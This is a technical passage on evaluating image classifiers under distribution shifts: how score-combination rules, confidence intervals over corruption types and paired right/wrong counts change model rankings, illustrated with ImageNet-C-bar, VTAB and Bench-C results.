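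The large CLIP network ranks first on natural shifts but third on artificial ones, where it trails EfficientNet-L2 by 14 points. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 comes last on natural shifts but keeps more of its accuracy on artificial shifts than either smaller CLIP network. No network that Feuer and colleagues tested kept at least 90% of its accuracy on artificial shifts.

Across the 16 networks with published results on both artificial shifts and real photographs, the rank correlation between the two sets of results is 0.53. It is about 0.90 for the eight networks that did not learn from captions and 0.48 for the eight that did. These values are rough because there are so few networks, but they suggest that artificial shifts rank conventionally trained networks well and caption-trained networks less reliably.

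The natural sets may also favour networks trained on web images. ImageNet's builders left out drawings and paintings, while web collections contain many. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that pretraining on Instagram images cut one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, but they could not tell whether artwork was still a distribution shift for that network. A high score on ImageNet-R can therefore reflect familiarity with the type of image tested, as it can on ImageNet-C.

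The ranking of the networks also depends on whether we compare their accuracy on shifted images or the share of clean accuracy they keep. Multiplying each network's clean accuracy by the share it keeps gives an accuracy on natural shifts of about 71% for both EfficientNet-L2 and the large CLIP network. On artificial shifts, it gives about 72% for EfficientNet-L2 and 51% for CLIP. These figures are estimates because several of the natural sets cover only some of ImageNet's categories.

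## Combining and reporting the scores

After an evaluator chooses the shifts and runs the tests, each classifier has a score for every shift and severity. The evaluator must also choose how to combine these scores, and that choice can change the ranking of the classifiers without changing any individual score.

### Five ways to combine the same scores

| Rule | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
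|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | How often does the classifier err if all tested conditions are equally common? | Categories with many members dominate |
| Mean of category means | How often does it err if all categories matter equally? | Someone has to draw the categories, and a category with one member counts as much as one with six |
| Weights from expected use | How often will it err on this user's pictures? | The weights may be wrong, and a rare but costly failure hardly affects the total |
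| Worst category | How bad are its results on the hardest category tested? | One category decides the score, and an untested one may be worse |
| Curve over severity | How strong can a shift get before errors become too frequent? | The same step can mean very different strengths for two corruptions |

This example uses the errors that Mintun and colleagues published for ImageNet-C-bar, their set of ten corruptions unlike those of ImageNet-C. An evaluator could sort the ten into three groups: six noise and wave patterns, three corruptions that cover parts of the picture (checkerboard and the two kinds of sparkle), and refraction. The "covered view" column is for an invented camera, with 80% of the weight on the covering corruptions and 10% on each of the other groups. All figures are errors in per cent.

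| Training | Plain mean | Mean of group means | Covered view | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.7 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoAugment | 55.7 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 59.5 |
| ANT | 53.9 | 51.3 | 54.6 | 56.0 |
| AugMix | 52.4 | 48.6 | 50.7 | 55.1 |
| DeepAugment | 51.0 | 48.7 | 52.3 | 53.8 |

DeepAugment has the lowest plain mean, but AugMix ties with it when the groups have equal weight and leads by 1.6 points for the camera with the covered view. ANT is 3.8 points better than standard training in the plain mean but 1.8 points worse for that camera.

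Giving each group equal weight raises refraction's share of the score from a tenth to a third, which is hard to justify for a single unusual distortion. Laugros and colleagues point out that corruptions in the same category still change somewhat different features of an image, so category means work better when each category has several members.

The worst-group column mixes scores from different groups, because the worst group is the covering corruptions for ANT and DeepAugment and the noise and wave patterns for the other three. A worst score can also hide differences between classifiers. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on corrupted microscope images of bowel tissue. Both networks scored lowest on motion blur, where they were almost equal, with 40.2% for ResNet-18 and 40.7% for ResNet-50. On defocus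 blur, ResNet-50 scored 72.3% and ResNet-18 scored 66.0%.

Their score is the probability that a prediction is correct after a random change to the image:

$$R(x,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\right], \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \gamma$$

Here δ is a random change of size at most γ, and y is the correct label. An adversarial test looks for the most harmful δ instead. The probability is more relevant to everyday faults, but it depends on the assumed distribution of δ, just as an average meant to reflect expected use depends on its weights.

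Curves over severity are most useful when the user has a maximum acceptable error in mind. The two hypothetical classifiers from earlier both average 40% error. A user who can accept at most 35% could use the one with steeply rising error on images up to severity 3, but couldn't use the one whose error stays near 40%.

Some rules use ranks instead of scores. Dehghani and colleagues describe the average rank, for which an evaluator ranks the models on each task and averages each model's ranks. This prevents tasks with large score differences between models from dominating, but a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 25. A more cautious version gives models the same rank if their accuracies fall into the same one-point band.

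### How the choice of tests changes the winner

Dehghani and colleagues call the effect of such choices the "benchmark lottery". Besides language tasks, they studied the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which has 19 image tasks in three categories. Seven tasks use ordinary photographs, four use images from specialist equipment such as satellites and microscopes, and eight test a model on the structure of a scene, for example by requiring it to count objects.

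They ranked 32 models by their overall score and by their score in each category, and the best model varied by category. The ranking on the eight structure tasks had a Kendall correlation of about 0.7 with the overall ranking, so roughly 15% of model pairs changed order. Rankings on different kinds of task probably differ more than this, because the overall score includes those eight tasks. For single tasks, the correlation with the overall ranking averaged about 0.60, and for some it was negative.

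VTAB has a repetition problem similar to ImageNet-C's. Two of its tasks use the same computer-generated scenes, which gives those scenes extra weight. Results on one of these tasks correlate negatively with the mean score.

VTAB's tasks differ from one another more than most corruptions do, so its figures don't apply to ImageNet-C. But an evaluator can run the same check on any set of shifts by leaving out one category at a time and seeing whether the top-ranked model changes.

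### An interval over corruption types

Leaving out categories shows how much a ranking depends on the shifts already in the test. To estimate how a method would do on other shifts, one has to treat the tested ones as a sample. The table shows AugMix's error minus the error of standard training on each corruption in ImageNet-C-bar, in percentage points, so negative values are improvements.

| Corruption | Difference | Corruption | Difference |
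|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise samples | −25.4 | Brown noise | +1.3 |
| Plasma noise | +0.5 | Perlin noise | −1.9 |
| Checkerboard | −3.3 | Sparkles | −0.1 |
| Sine waves | −8.4 | Inverse sparkles | −0.3 |
| Single-frequency noise | −11.6 | Caustic refraction | −3.6 |

(Mintun and colleagues' two tables of these results swap the names of the two sparkles, which doesn't affect the average.)

The mean difference is −5.3 points and the standard deviation s is 8.2. The standard error and the 95% interval are

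$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{8.2}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 2.6 \qquad\qquad -5.3 \pm 2.26 \times 2.6 \approx -11.1 \text{ to } 0.6$$

The factor 2.26 comes from the t-distribution for ten values. The interval includes zero, so these ten results alone don't rule out that AugMix has no average benefit across a wider population of such corruptions.

Other kinds of uncertainty are much smaller. Mintun and colleagues trained each network five times, and the average error on ImageNet-C-bar had a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs. An interval based on those runs would be about −5.6 to −5.0. The choice of photographs also matters little, because with 50,000 validation images the standard error of each network's average is at most 0.22 points. Retraining AugMix or testing it on similar photographs would therefore give nearly the same result on these ten corruptions. Neither calculation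 covers a different set of ten, so reporting "±0.2" can make the result seem more precise than it is.

The wide interval assumes that the ten corruptions are a random sample, but Mintun and colleagues picked the ten that were most unlike ImageNet-C from 30 candidates. If those 30 were the whole population and the ten were a random draw from it, the interval would shrink to about −10.1 to −0.5 and exclude zero. Whether the interval includes zero therefore depends on which population a reader has in mind, and it would be a mistake to treat zero as a pass mark. For a reader who cares only about these ten corruptions, the choice of types adds no uncertainty, and AugMix is better on average.

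Blue noise samples account for nearly half of the total improvement. Without them, the mean difference is −3.0 points and the interval is −6.4 to 0.3. This outlier therefore increases AugMix's average improvement but makes the estimate less certain. It also makes the t-interval less reliable, because with so few differences the method assumes that their distribution is roughly bell-shaped. Dropping the outlier after seeing the results would be cherry-picking, so a careful report would give the mean both with and without it.

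The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix has a larger mean difference, −9.4 points, but its interval is even wider, from −18.6 to −0.2. It improves the scores on two corruptions by more than 30 points and changes the scores on seven by less than four. To estimate AugMix's mean difference to within two points, an evaluator would need around 65 corruption types with the same spread.

In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn and Gopalan (2025) recommend other ways to estimate this uncertainty and try them on VTAB. One is the bootstrap, in which an evaluator in the example above would draw ten corruptions from the ten at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the mean, and do this thousands of times to see how much the mean varies. They also use multilevel models, which estimate variation within and between groups of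 tasks. Their analysis can reveal a model that does very well on certain types of task despite a poor overall score. None of these methods can make up for a kind of shift that is missing from the sample.

### Counting predictions that turn wrong or right

Even the score for a single corruption combines two opposite changes. Some images that the classifier got right before the shift turn wrong, and some that it got wrong turn right. Paired reporting gives both counts. If h is the share of images that turn wrong and r the share that turn right, then

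$$\text{accuracy lost} = h - r$$

Suppose two networks both fall from 80% to 70% accuracy. Network A's predictions change from right to wrong on 10% of the images and never from wrong to right, while network B's change from right to wrong on 25% and from wrong to right on 15%. B's predictions are much less stable, but a reader who sees only the two accuracies can't tell the networks apart. The reader can work out only that between 10% and 30% of the predictions changed from right to wrong.

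Pairing also affects how accurately a test measures the loss. With N images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{h + r - (h-r)^2}{N}}$$

For 1,000 images, this gives 0.9 points for network A and 2.0 for network B. Treating the clean and shifted results as separate samples would give 1.9 points for both.

In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured these quantities for 44 classifiers. They applied nine corruptions at two severities to 10,000 ImageNet images and also used the screen and print captures of ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES-Diverse. They call captures "mild" if the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy under those camera conditions.

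| Test | Images that turned wrong or right | Variance with pairing, compared with separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Digital corruptions | 13.9% | 0.32 |
| Mild screen captures | 16.0% | 0.47 |
| Mild print captures | 32.3% | 0.71 |

On digital corruptions, pairing cut the standard error of the accuracy change by about 40%. Overall accuracies alone would have placed the share of changed images within a range about 47 points wide on average, when the actual share was 13.9%. Accuracies for each class narrow that range to about 28 points.

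Paired counts still leave out changes in confidence. Many systems accept a prediction only if its confidence is above a threshold and pass the rest to a person. An image can stay correctly classified while its confidence drops below the threshold, which creates extra work without changing accuracy. Wei and colleagues proved that even full counts of right, wrong and changed answers generally don't determine how often this happens. To measure it, an evaluator has to keep the prediction and confidence for each image, before and after the shift.

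### Bench-C

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, present a paired test called Bench-C. It's for models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, so its figures don't apply directly to classifiers. They built it as follows:

1. They collected 4,000 questions from six existing benchmarks and applied 19 corruptions at five severities to the images.
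2. They ran three small models and kept the 1,750 questions on which every model's answer varied with severity for at least one corruption.
3. They scored each question for how much the answers varied and how much its image and text differed from those already chosen, and kept the 849 with above-average scores.

They then tested 13 models on the 849 questions, with these results over all models, corruptions and severities:

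| | Right after corruption | Wrong after corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 39.9% | 12.0% |
| Wrong before | 4.8% | 43.2% |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, from 52.0% to 44.7%, but 16.9% of the answers changed between right and wrong. For every five answers that turned wrong, two turned right. Sui and colleagues don't regard the answers that turned right as a sign of robustness. As severity rose, the corruption did more damage to answers that had been right and also moved more of the wrong ones towards the correct option, which suggests the answers were becoming unstable.

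Two models can lose similar amounts of accuracy but differ in how often corruption changes their answers. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points for Emu3-Chat and 4.0 for Falcon2-VLM, but Emu3-Chat gave the same answer before and after corruption 79.6% of the time, compared with 73.7% for Falcon2-VLM. A switch from one wrong option to another counts as a change.

Sui and colleagues warn that Bench-C doesn't estimate how often failures occur naturally, because they chose questions whose answers change under corruption. As with the hard images in ImageNet-D, this selection raises the failure rate. The set of questions also depends somewhat on which three models were used to select it. Repeating the selection without one of them would keep between 641 and 690 of the 849 questions.

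### Using paired results to plan physical tests

Photographing objects under many conditions is expensive, so Wei and colleagues asked whether digital corruptions could help them choose which images to photograph first. They took the images a classifier got right without any shift and applied 18 combinations of corruption and severity to each. For each image, they then averaged the probability the classifier gave the correct label, and they treated images with a low average as risky.

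The riskiest 20% of the images contained 67% of the failures on mild screen captures and 45% of those on mild print captures. The 20% with the lowest confidence before any shift contained 58% and 36%, and a random 20% would contain about 20% of each.

The gain depended on matching each score to its own image. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the ranking was only slightly better than chance. The ranking was also close to chance on the most extreme print captures, where most images fail. The team first explored the method on the same images they used to evaluate it, though swapping the development and evaluation halves gave similar gains on mild captures. The method still needs to be tested with other cameras and photographs.

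### A procedure for evaluators

1. List the shifts that the classifier will meet in use, and choose the weights and the rule for combining scores before looking at any results.
2. Include several shifts from each category, with enough severities to show where errors become too frequent. Keep some shifts that are unlike the training augmentations for the final test.
3. Run every classifier on the same images with and without each shift, and save each prediction and its confidence.
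4. Calculate the score by the chosen rule, then by at least one other rule, and then with each category left out in turn. If the winner changes, say so instead of naming one.
5. Give the variation between training runs separately from the variation between types of shift.
6. Compare the ranking with results on real photographs from the intended setting, even if there are only a few hundred.

### What a report should state

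| Information | What a reader can infer without it | What a reader cannot infer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts included and left out | How the classifiers compare on some unspecified set | Whether the test covered a particular problem, such as a partly blocked lens |
| Severities | Which kinds of shift cause errors | Whether errors start with light haze or only in dense fog |
| Weights | The score for each shift, if the report gives these | What the total represents, or whether another paper's total is comparable |
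| Training augmentations | How accurate the classifier is on these test images | Whether it would do as well on shifts unlike its training images |
| Filtering | How the classifiers did on the images that were kept | How often they fail on unselected images, and whether the filter favours one of them |
| Score for each shift | The average under the evaluator's weights | Where the classifier fails, and whether other weights would change the ranking |

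The individual scores are the most useful of these because readers can use them to apply different weights, find the worst category and calculate an interval over types. They don't show how many predictions changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, so an evaluator should also publish those counts or the saved predictions.
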